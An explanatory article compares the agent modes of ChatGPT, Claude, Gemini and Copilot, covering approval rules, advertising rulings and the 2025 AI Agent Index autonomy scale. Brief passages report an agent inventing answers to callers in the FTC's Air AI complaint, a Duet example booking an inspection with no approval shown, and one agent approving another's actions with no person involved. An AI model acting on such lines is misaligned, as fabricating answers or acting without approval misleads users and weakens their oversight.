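# How the agentic abilities of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are compared and measured

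## The four assistants and their agent modes

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are AI assistants best known as chat programs, in which a language model answers questions a person types. Since late 2024 the companies have also offered them as agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal a person has set, and the part of an assistant that works this way is its agent mode. Developers, independent testers and reviewers compare the four on what their agents can finish and how much a person still has to do. Many of these comparisons use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

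In ordinary chat, the model does only part of a task such as filing an expense claim. Suppose an employee returns from a work trip with eleven receipts in her inbox. She finds the emails, uploads the attachments and asks for a table of dates, amounts and categories. The model reads the images and writes the table, and it may flag a minibar charge on the hotel bill. She then opens her company's expense site, types in the eleven lines, attaches the files and submits the claim.

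In an agent mode, she types one sentence asking for the claim. The agent searches her mailbox for the travel dates, opens the attachments, looks up the exchange rate, opens the expense site and fills in the form. Depending on its settings, it either submits the claim or stops before submitting so that she can check the form.

The model itself still only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and runs it step by step. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a mailbox search, a file reader or a currency table. At each step, the harness sends the model the goal, the list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished, the agent reaches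 a limit or it needs the user. If the expense site offers no direct connection for software, the agent can fall back on computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The harness sends a screenshot, the model replies with a position to click or text to type, and the harness sends a new screenshot. Computer use works with almost any program, but it usually takes many more steps than a direct connection, and any of them can go wrong.

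### Capability, autonomy and reliability

Agentic capability is what an agent can complete when it is allowed to act. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing, approving or correcting it. One scale grades autonomy from L1, where the user operates the agent, to L5, where the user only observes. An agent that submits a claim full of errors without asking anyone is very autonomous but not very capable. Now suppose two agents both fill in the eleven lines correctly, and one submits the claim while the other stops and waits. They are equally capable on this task, but their autonomy differs because one of the companies decided that a claim for money should need a person's approval. A tester who marks the second agent down for stopping is measuring that design choice rather than its capability.

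A single score can hide an agent's reliability, meaning whether it gets the same result on repeated tries. Say a tester gives an agent a hundred different claims, one try each, and it completes 60. The agent may have an independent 60 percent chance of success on every try. It would then have a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of getting a given claim right five times out of five, and a 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent, chance of getting it right at least once in five. But an agent that always handles typed receipts and always fails on handwritten ones could also score 60. For that agent both figures, averaged over the hundred claims, are 60 percent. A customer should much prefer the second agent, since she can learn which claims to handle herself. A tester who tries each claim only once cannot distinguish the two agents, and real agents presumably fall somewhere between them.

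### Models, apps and harnesses

It also matters what the tester was testing. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who regularly writes guides to choosing an AI, proposed a division in February 2026 that many people now use. His *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era* (Mollick, 2026) separates models, the underlying systems such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6; apps, the products a person opens, such as the ChatGPT website; and harnesses, which let the model use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Mollick proposed the division because, until a few months earlier, "using AI" had meant a back-and-forth conversation for the vast majority of people, and their main choice was which model to use. Now that the same Opus 4.6 can either answer in a chat window or work for hours inside a coding harness, customers can no longer tell what they are getting from the model's name alone.

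The layers also change at different times, often under an unchanged product name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that ChatGPT Work, the company's agent mode for office tasks, received GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The models in Work did not change when GPT-6 reached the ordinary chat tab on 7 October. With the October release of Terra, the default presets could give some Plus and Pro subscribers Terra at medium effort and others Sol at light effort. A reviewer who reports only that "ChatGPT" passed or failed a task has therefore left out much of what anyone would need to repeat the test. The harness also affects the result, and testers have measured its effect separately.

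### What each company sells

OpenAI has replaced its agent products quickly. Operator, released as a research preview in January 2025, used a web browser on the user's behalf. In its launch post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had trouble with complex interfaces, such as those for making slideshows or managing calendars. ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025 and combined Operator's browsing with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long reports from web sources. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to analyse three competitors and create a slide deck, a kind of task Operator had struggled with. OpenAI now labels that post outdated.

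ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, lasted less than ten months. OpenAI unveiled it on 21 October 2025 (Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*). It ran only on Macs at first, and its agent mode was available as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). In July 2026, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would shut down on 9 August and that its browsing functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex. Any review of Atlas's agent mode now describes a discontinued product.

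Three OpenAI agents remain current. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). It gathers material from connected apps, produces documents, spreadsheets and slides, and can work on a project for hours. On a desktop computer it can also open local files, browse the web in a built-in browser and operate other programs through computer use, and it can run on a schedule. It is the obvious OpenAI product to use for the expense claim. Codex, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, is the coding agent whose technology Work builds on. By July 2026 more than 5 million people used it each week, and OpenAI counted over a million who used it for work outside software development. The Codex app merged into the ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July. In September OpenAI added Codex Cloud, which gives each coding task its own isolated workspace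 and keeps running while the user's computer is asleep.

Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, watch a user's accounts and propose assignments, whereas users give ChatGPT Work its assignments. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot works out from the calendar that its user will miss dinner, suggests two deliveries with prices, and holds the order until the user approves it. Dots began on the more expensive plans, partly because they need a lot of computing power, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026). Since 2 December they have been available worldwide on Plus, Pro and both Business plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also describes them as on by default for Enterprise customers,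 but Ortiz dates that change to 13 January 2027, after a free trial.

Anthropic released computer use to developers in beta in October 2024. It followed with Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025 and Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act inside the user's browser, in August 2025. In January 2026, Claude Cowork brought similar agent abilities to people who do not program. In September 2026, Anthropic combined Cowork with ordinary Claude chat and let assignments continue after users closed their laptops, according to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. Because chat and the agent mode are now one product, the name "Claude" is less exact than it was.

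Anthropic announced Duet, its counterpart to Dots, on 21 October 2026. Duet sends a morning briefing, checks connected accounts through the day, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, it is a research preview, with a waitlist, for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. It runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. The same page still lists Claude Code, Cowork and Claude in Chrome as products. Duet's background checks count against the same allowance as the user's own chats, and Shao reports that Anthropic spaces them a few hours apart because constant checking would use up the allowance much faster.

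Google's agent features are the hardest to compare with those of the other assistants. Gemini Computer Use, released in October 2025, is a model for developers who want to build browser agents. In November 2025 Google added an agent feature to the Gemini app, at first only for its most expensive plan. *一般業務向けAIエージェントの比較*, the Japanese edition of a comparison of office agents by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists two more Google products as of September 2026. Gemini Enterprise (October 2025) searches and works across a company's data, and Google Workspace Studio (December 2025) lets employees build agents without writing code. Both office products run only on the web, and neither can operate a browser. A Workspace Studio agent could collect the eleven receipts from Gmail into a spreadsheet, but it could not use an expense site that has no connector.

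Gemini Spark is Google's newer attempt at a general agent. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in July 2026 that it had "yet to prove itself" and that Google still had no established rival to Codex, ChatGPT Work or Cowork. He was commenting on a newer edition of Mollick's guide, which had dropped Gemini from its list (Willison, 2026). This is one experienced user's judgement and isn't based on measurements. Artificial Analysis left Spark out of its September comparison.

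Microsoft has the opposite problem, because it uses one name for many products. GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as a tool that completes programmers' code and has since gained an agent that takes on whole coding tasks. Copilot Studio, introduced in November 2023, lets companies build their own agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, released to businesses the same month, works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft also offers a general Copilot assistant for consumers. Artificial Analysis notes that a Premium subscription adds agents named Researcher and Analyst and a feature that browses the web in Microsoft's Edge browser. Copilot Cowork, introduced in March 2026, is the closest match to ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. It plans and carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and the Office programs, running in the background inside the customer's own Microsoft cloud. Someone who asks "Copilot"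 to deal with the receipts could get advice or a filled-in spreadsheet, depending on which Copilot they are using.

The table compares the agents for general office work. Its entries for Claude Cowork, Google and Microsoft come from Artificial Analysis and describe the agents as of September 2026. The entries for OpenAI and Duet come from the makers' pages and press reports from July to December.

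| Product | Where it runs | What it can act on | When it asks permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | Web, phone, Windows and Mac | Connected apps and files; on desktop also local files, programs and a browser | Before important actions; the user sets when it checks in |
| Dots | Own cloud computer; reached through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams | Over 4,000 apps, and websites it can sign in to | Before purchases, and wherever the user's rules require it |
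| Claude Cowork | Cloud; web, desktop and phone | Local files on desktop, connected tools, browser, computer use | No rule listed |
| Claude Duet | Its own app | Email, calendar and over 6,000 connectors and plugins | Before payments and before sending email, in Anthropic's examples |
| Gemini Enterprise | Web | Company data through connectors | No rule listed |
| Google Workspace Studio | Web | Gmail, Sheets, Docs and connected outside apps | No rule listed |
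| Microsoft Copilot | Web, desktop and phone | Files, Office programs, web pages in Edge | No rule listed |
| Copilot Cowork | Web, Windows and Mac | Outlook, Teams, Excel, Word, PowerPoint, browser | At checkpoints, for clarifications and for approvals |

"No rule listed" means that Artificial Analysis gives none, though the product may well ask for approval. The firm compares agents by platform, price, open-source status, choice of model, access to local files and ability to operate a browser, but has no column for approvals. The comparison is a reasonable way to show what an agent can access, but a buyer can't learn from it how much most of the agents will do without approval.

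Even when companies describe their approvals, they use the word for different arrangements. In ChatGPT Work, a feature called Auto-review has a second model check important actions before they happen, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also promises a separate check before a dot acts. Such checks may well prevent mistakes, but they don't make an agent less autonomous, because they don't involve a person.

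A company can give an agent more autonomy without giving it a new skill, as OpenAI has done with passwords. OpenAI trained Operator to hand control back to the user for sensitive details such as passwords, and ChatGPT agent prompted the user to log in. Since December 2026, dots can sign in to websites by themselves with a stored password, Ortiz reports. OpenAI changed what it lets the agent do and built safeguards around the sign-in. Changing a password is still left to the user, according to Keverenge, and a dot doing background research that nobody asked for is limited to read-only tools.

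Duet's division between what it does alone and what it asks about first is similar, but less clear. Anthropic promises that it "waits for your ok when it matters", and gives the example of the owner of a small chain of cafés who is opening a new branch. Duet fills in the form for a health permit and pays the $640 fee only after the owner taps a button. It also drafts an email to an investor and asks before sending it. But in the same exchange, Duet mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November, and the example shows no approval for that request.

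## What an advertised agent feature must specify before it can be tested

Anthropic's promise that Duet will wait for approval "when it matters" can't be tested until someone specifies when it matters. Advertising for agents contains many phrases like this. The National Advertising Division (2025), which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to regulate its own advertising, reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own initiative and closed the review on 30 May 2025. The review covered features that wrote and summarised documents, not an agent mode, and Copilot Cowork came ten months later. But the Division had to decide what each claim meant and what evidence would support it, and a tester of agents must do the same.

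### The Copilot decision

Some of the claims were about what Copilot could do. On its website, Microsoft told buyers that Copilot could "synthesize and summarize large amounts of data" and that it worked "seamlessly across all your data". Business Chat, a Copilot chat window with access to a company's files, could supposedly draft new content from whatever material the user named. The productivity claims were that users completed everyday tasks 29 percent faster and wrote first drafts 43 percent faster, and that a company could expect a return of 112 to 457 percent over three years.

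Under the Division's rules, an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for every message that readers could reasonably take from an advertisement, including unintended ones. How much evidence is enough depends on factors such as the consequences of a false claim and how easily the company could have tested it. The evidence can be imperfect, but it must fit the claim, and a claim with exact numbers needs equally precise data. Microsoft submitted product demonstrations, support pages, press releases, internal records of complaints and failed operations, and studies of productivity and financial return.

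The demonstrations were enough to support the plain statements that Copilot can summarise and draft. That seems right, since "can" means little more than that something is possible, though a demonstration doesn't show how often it works. The Division also thought that the unqualified phrase "large amounts of data" would suggest to readers that Copilot had no important limits on the files it could handle. It had several, including 80,000 words for summarising and 3,000 for rewriting. (The decision equates these with about 60 and 10 pages, so one of the page counts is presumably wrong.) Microsoft listed the limits on support pages, but the advertising claims didn't link to those pages, and the Division did not accept them as clear disclosures.

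The Division accepted this claim based on usage records. Few customers had complained about file limits, and in a typical work week very few uploads failed or produced cut-off results, so the Division concluded that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot. This is decent evidence, but a log of failed uploads leaves out people who have already learned not to try long files.

Microsoft did worse on "seamlessly". Business Chat could only produce text, so a user who had it draft a presentation then had to copy the words into PowerPoint, whereas the Copilot inside PowerPoint could make the slides. The Division consulted a dictionary and decided that "seamlessly" could reasonably be read as promising fewer manual steps. Since Microsoft called both products Copilot, buyers would not necessarily know that they differed. Microsoft replied that its buyers were mainly technical and business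 managers, who could question a sales representative during a sales process of about nine months. The Division answered that a later explanation cannot correct a misleading advertisement, and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose what Business Chat could not do. This part of the decision applies most directly to agents, because people buy an agent largely to avoid such copying and pasting, and a tester can count the manual steps that remain.

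The only productivity claim the Division judged on its merits was that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users "say they are more productive" after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. Microsoft had surveyed 885 people who used Copilot at work, asking them to rate their agreement with statements about its benefits from 1 to 5. The Division accepted that the survey showed a perception of higher productivity, but it thought the exact percentages and weeks made the claim an objective one, even with the word "say". The answers may also be biased, because people know that Copilot is supposed to make them productive. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. That is a fair point about adoption, but people can also enjoy a tool that slows them down. To show a productivity gain, Microsoft would have needed something like timed work on comparable tasks with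 and without Copilot, including a check on quality.

The Division did not discuss another weakness in the rising percentages. The study's description suggests that Microsoft compared three groups of users by how long they had used Copilot. If so, people who found it useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week, which would raise the percentage without anyone becoming more productive. The Division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

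During the review, Microsoft withdrew five other productivity claims, including the 29 and 43 percent figures and the projected return. It told the Division it had done so in the ordinary course of business. The Division therefore did not examine whether Copilot made everyday tasks 29 percent faster, one of the easiest claims to test, or any of the other four. One of those, "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours", could not have been tested as written, because it must be a total for a number of employees that the claim doesn't state. For 420 employees it would be an hour each, and for 10,000 about two and a half minutes.

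In its reply, Microsoft welcomed the finding that its evidence supported the claims about what Copilot could do. It disagreed with the Division about how the advertising was phrased and what it implied, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

### Agent washing

The Division could take for granted that Copilot was an AI assistant, but sellers of agents disagree about what counts as an agent. In June 2025, the research and consulting firm Gartner (2025) accused many of them of "agent washing", or renaming existing chatbots, assistants or automation software as agents without adding substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real".

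Gartner's announcement doesn't list the 130 companies or explain how the firm counted them, so another analyst could not repeat the count. Gartner also sells guidance to technology buyers, so it benefits when the market looks confusing, and the same announcement promotes a report for its clients and a series of its conferences. The practice is real, but the figure of 130 is best treated as Gartner's opinion.

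A later Gartner survey, published in October 2025, found that 45 percent of marketing-technology leaders with agents in trials or in use thought that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance (Gartner, 2025). Like Microsoft's survey, it measured perception. Customers may also have contributed to the problem, since half of the leaders said that their own organisations lacked the technical and data systems needed to deploy agents.

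In May 2026, Gartner defined autonomy more precisely for supply chain planning software. Truly autonomous software generates plans, selects the best one and carries it out without human intervention (Gartner, 2026). A tester can check each of these steps separately. Gartner said that most products had not reached this level and that vendors who claimed to offer it before 2027 were exaggerating.

Two products can both be real agents and still differ on whether a person approves their work. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, describes an essay on marketing software by Shelly Palmer, a Syracuse University professor who also runs a consultancy. Palmer would ask a vendor who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns and whom it works for. Vendors' most consequential disagreement is about approval. Klaviyo, for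 example, includes human sign-off in its definition of agentic marketing, while Amazon's guide leaves it out. Palmer did not try the questions on any product. A buyer could learn from the answers how a vendor designed its agent, but would still have to find out whether it works.

### Regulators' actions on agent claims

The clearest government case concerns a much cruder product than any of the four assistants. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which sold business coaching and software for automated phone calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes Air AI's advertised claims that the software could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, act on its own across more than 5,000 applications and replace a full-time sales representative, and that it "requires zero management".

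According to the complaint, the software often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments or record an email address. Customers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer, who had bought a licence to resell the software, spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. His test agent only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and book follow-up meetings. It read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers when he had not supplied any.

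These are allegations, and Air AI settled in 2026. The FTC's proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, most of which it would suspend because the company and its operators could not pay. They would pay $50,000 and be banned from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product. Much of the case concerned false promises about earnings and refunds, so the settlement doesn't establish how well an agent must perform before a company may call it autonomous. The FTC didn't need to decide that, because an agent that can't record an email address will fail almost any test of whether it can replace a sales representative. The details of a test start to matter when an agent works most of the time, as the agents from the four large companies may.

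Other recent cases are less relevant. In February, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases about deceptive AI marketing since April 2025. One was against Growth Cave, which had advertised "AI software" that would automate nearly all of the work in a business it helped customers start. Growth Cave settled on 27 January 2026, and the AI claim was one of several allegations, according to the trade site Everything-PR. The National Advertising Division has continued to review AI products, but its recent cases concern monitoring devices. One, which it closed in August 2026, covered a claim to detect falls "with over 99% accuracy", according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. In another, about a baby monitor, the seller submitted test results, but the Division seemed concerned that it had not seen the method behind them, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines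 AI Claims*. That concern applies to agents too, because many of their makers publish results with little description of the test.

### Turning "for hours" into a measure

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it promised that the agent could "stay with a project for hours if needed" and deliver "finished work". Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) noted that in the site's earlier trial of Atlas's agent mode, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes.

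Running time alone would be a poor test, because a slow agent would pass more easily than a fast one, and an agent could work on a spreadsheet all afternoon and ruin it. The claim also includes the words "if needed", so an agent that finishes in ten minutes has not broken the promise. A useful test therefore has to cover the second half of the claim too, by giving the agent work that would take a person hours and checking whether it finishes.

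Before testing an advertised agent feature, a tester has to specify the tasks, the environment and accounts, the human help allowed, what counts as finished, the number of attempts, the cost and what the feature will be compared with. For example, one task OpenAI suggests is analysing a month-end budget variance, which means comparing each department's spending with its budget and explaining the differences.

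A tester could collect 20 past month-end reports from several companies, each of which took an experienced analyst about four hours. The tester should choose them before seeing how the agent does. Some should be awkward, say because a department changed its name halfway through the year. Old reports are convenient because a finished version already exists for comparison, but the tester must make sure the agent can't find that version in a connected folder.

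The tester has to record the subscription plan, the model and its settings, whether the agent ran on the web or on a desktop, and which accounts it could access. A company's administrators can restrict plugins, browser use and network access, so ChatGPT Work may be able to do quite different things at two companies. Test copies of the accounts are safer than real ones because a mistaken email won't reach a real recipient, but they are probably also tidier, which makes the task easier.

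Human help is harder to specify, because OpenAI advertises both independence and supervision. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation*, describes an agent that completes the stages of a project independently while users monitor its progress and answer its questions. A tester could prepare a sheet of answers and allow no other help, or let an analyst steer the agent freely and count how often she steps in. Approvals and waiting time each need a separate rule. If the agent asks a question at 6 p.m. and the analyst answers at 9 a.m. the next day, the agent has stayed with the project for 15 more hours without doing any work.

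"Finished" could mean that a spreadsheet and slides exist, or that the finance director could use them without changes. To test the stricter meaning, a grader might check that every figure matches the accounts, that the source documents support each explanation, and that the slide totals match the spreadsheet. Ideally, the grader would not know whether a person or an agent had prepared the report.

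One try per report can't show how reliable the agent is, and even ten successes in ten tries leave a good deal of doubt. An agent with a 74 percent chance of success on each independent try would succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A customer who used such an agent for a monthly report could expect about three bad reports a year.

Cost includes the subscription and the analyst's time. OpenAI warns that more complex tasks may use more of a plan's allowance, so the tester has to decide whether a run that exhausts it counts as a failure. The time the analyst spends connecting accounts, answering questions and checking the result may well cost more than the computing.

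Finally, the result needs a comparator, such as an analyst working alone, the same analyst with ordinary ChatGPT, or a rival agent. OpenAI compares ChatGPT Work with its own earlier practice. It says its finance team cut month-end close and forecasting "from days to hours", and its sales team produced a trial product for a customer within 24 hours instead of the usual weeks. OpenAI gives no method for either comparison, so a reader can't tell how many months the finance figure covers or whether it includes checking. A technical team also worked on the trial product, so it is hard to tell how much of the time saved came from the agent.

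### Two tests with opposite verdicts

Two careful testers could fill in these details differently and disagree about whether ChatGPT Work can handle month-end reports. One might test whether it helps an analyst who is working with it, while the other tests whether it can prepare the reports overnight.

| | Assisted test | Unattended test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 past month-end reports, about four analyst hours each | The same 20 reports |
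| Environment and accounts | Desktop app with the company's usual accounts | The same |
| Human help | The analyst answers questions and corrects the agent | Approvals only |
| Finished | The analyst accepts the report after minor edits | The report passes every check without edits |
| Attempts | Three per report, at least one must succeed | Three per report, all must succeed |
| Cost | No limit on usage | Only the plan's included usage |
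| Comparator | The analyst using ordinary ChatGPT | The analyst working alone |

Suppose the agent passes the assisted test on 18 of the 20 reports, while the analyst with ordinary ChatGPT passes on 9. The first tester would say that ChatGPT Work handles month-end reports and is a large improvement on chat. Suppose the agent also passes the unattended test on 4 of the 20, while the analyst's own reports pass on 17. The second tester would say that it can't do the job. Both would be right about the use they had in mind, and both could cite OpenAI's announcement to defend their rules, since it describes users steering the work and the agent completing steps "independently".

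The rule about attempts could by itself produce most of this disagreement. An agent with an independent 55 percent chance of success on each try would satisfy the first tester's rule on 91 percent of reports and the second tester's on 17 percent.

### Claims with no agreed measure, and the case for loose wording

A claim that an agent completes a kind of task, or that it saves time, becomes testable once someone has specified these details. Suppose a report takes H hours by hand, supervising and checking the agent takes s hours, and the result is usable with probability p. If the analyst redoes every bad report from scratch, her expected time with the agent is s + (1 − p)H, so she saves time only if p is greater than s/H. With four hours by hand and an hour and a half of supervision, the agent has to succeed more than 37.5 percent of the time. At 55 percent she would spend 3.3 hours on average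 and save about 40 minutes, even though the agent fails on almost half of the reports. This assumes she notices every bad report. An error that reaches the finance director could easily do more harm than the saved time is worth.

It is unclear how to test whether an agent is "proactive" or "works like a colleague". A tester could count an agent's suggestions and measure the share that its user accepts. But if one agent makes 40 suggestions and the user accepts 10, while another makes 4 and the user accepts 3, testers have no agreed way to decide which is more proactive. Some users would also prefer an agent that suggests nothing. "Like a colleague" is even harder to test, because it could refer to memory, judgement, initiative or just a friendly tone.

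Advertising regulators leave some room for vague claims. In August 2026, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published guidance on advertisements for AI assistants. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* calls "productivity" a nebulous idea and says the ASA may treat claims about it as opinion or puffery (obvious exaggeration). Its example is a car insurer that said its insurance "really solves your problems". Objective claims about what a product can do still need evidence. Relying on vague wording is also risky, since the National Advertising Division found that the word "seamlessly" made a factual claim about manual steps.

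There are also good practical reasons for loose wording. ChatGPT Work launched with GPT-5.6 in July and had newer models by autumn, so a success rate from July would soon have described an outdated product. Testing three attempts at each of 20 reports, with an hour and a half of supervision per attempt, would take an analyst 90 hours, and a lawyer or a teacher would learn little from the result. An exact figure that is outdated or comes from someone else's job could mislead a buyer more than "for hours if needed" does. The National Advertising Division accepts that new technologies may lack standard tests, and under certain conditions it allows companies to rely on their own.

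OpenAI's advice to begin with a task the user already knows well is sensible for the same reason. The user can recognise a bad result and needs the task done. Although the trial is small, it may be more informative for her purposes than a published average.

These are good reasons for OpenAI not to promise every customer a particular success rate, but weaker reasons for leaving out the details of results it already advertises. OpenAI could say how many month-ends its finance team has completed with ChatGPT Work, which model the team used and how long people spent checking the reports. A result published with its date and model name would remain an accurate record after the product changed.

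## Grading autonomy from public documents: the 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded the autonomy of 30 agents, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, using public documents such as help pages and launch posts. Testing whether an agent can do a job takes weeks, but how often it stops to ask a person is partly its maker's decision, and makers tend to describe such decisions in these documents. The Index came out in February 2026 and was presented at an academic conference in June. Its grades follow a five-level scale that Feng and two colleagues published in 2025.

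### The five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Each level is named after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, the paper uses a single hypothetical agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user asks it how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

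| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she asks and completes her code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent summarises reports while she analyses the data, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment and request changes, but she may have no way to take control. |
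| L4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or her approval of the report's format. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but can't otherwise affect what it does. |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both levels. Feng and colleagues distinguish them by what the agent asks. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent has already decided on a short document with bullet points and asks the user only to confirm it.

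The model, tools and request are the same at all five levels, so only the design changes. This is the paper's main argument for treating autonomy as a decision developers can make separately from capability. I think the argument works better in one direction than the other.

A company can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every step, but removing those requests won't enable a weak agent to finish a hard task alone. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy and add that even a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

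L4 isn't a better score than L2. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work by experts, and L2 for people who want to learn a skill while using the agent. The level also doesn't show how much damage an agent could do. One of their examples, an agent that runs continuously in the background with only a calculator as a tool, is highly autonomous but can do very little.

In this grading, a user is whoever or whatever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. If one agent starts a second and approves its actions, the second could be at L4 without a person approving anything. A buyer will usually want to count only people as users.

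The names of the levels can also mislead. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), also covered in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the names describe the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3, the reverse of their order in Feng's scale. A company that advertises a "level 3" agent should name the scale. Feng's scale has some use outside the Index. For example, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for organisations that build their own agents, adopts it and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

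### How the Index works

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for significant agents and then checking the results against other lists. A product had to meet four agency criteria:

- **Autonomy:** it reaches at least L2.
- **Goal complexity:** it can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own.
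- **Environmental interaction:** it can choose its tools and change things on a computer, as opposed to only talking.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product also had to be public, usable without programming skills, suitable for general tasks, and either popular or made by an important developer. These rules affected Microsoft most. Staufer and colleagues excluded GitHub Copilot because it only does coding, but kept Claude Code because people can use it for other work. They included Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, but did not focus on the ready-made Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the Index has no separate grade for the Copilot that many office workers use.

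The 2025 AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total, on subjects from price to emergency stops. One field gives the autonomy level, and another lists the actions that need a user's approval. Seven authors filled in the fields. Each took certain kinds of field across all the products, which should make the grades more consistent than if each had taken a few products. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and company policies. Where possible they also opened accounts and looked at the interface, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behave. "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed the feature was absent.

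A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled disagreements on 37 fields, less than 3 percent of the total. This low rate is weak evidence that the autonomy grades are reliable, because there are only 30 of them and all 30 could have been among the disputed fields. The team also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23 percent responded, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments, so a company's silence doesn't mean it agreed with its grade.

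### The grades

Staufer and colleagues describe Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as chat-first assistants and place them at L1 to L3 because each carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next prompt. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* and *Gemini* entries on the project's website give lower grades, L1 to L2, with the same explanation word for word. Gemini's entry mentions an agent mode in the app, but the explanation covers only ordinary chat, so the grade probably doesn't apply to agent mode.

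The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry grades the agent at L2 to L4, with a separate reason for each level. The user can take over the browser and hand it back (L2). The agent can ask for feedback (L3), and in some cases it goes ahead if the user doesn't answer (L4). It still needs the user for certain steps, such as paying for the items in a shopping cart.

Claude Code has an even wider range, L1 to L4, because its level depends on a setting the user can change. In plan mode it works much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval turned on, it can take many steps without asking. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, has features of three levels at once. The two ranges look alike, so a reader has to open the entries to learn the difference.

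The 2025 AI Agent Index places browser agents at L4 to L5, the highest range for any group. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Perplexity's Comet browser can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. ChatGPT Atlas, also in this group, had a "watch mode" in which the user oversees critical actions. L5 allows the user no involvement, so it seems too high for Atlas.

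The 2025 AI Agent Index grades Copilot Studio and similar business platforms separately for design and use. While an employee is building an agent, she makes most of the choices and the software helps (L1 to L2). Once the company has deployed the agent, an event such as a new email can start it, and it may finish the task without involving anyone. The Index places these deployed agents at L3 to L5.

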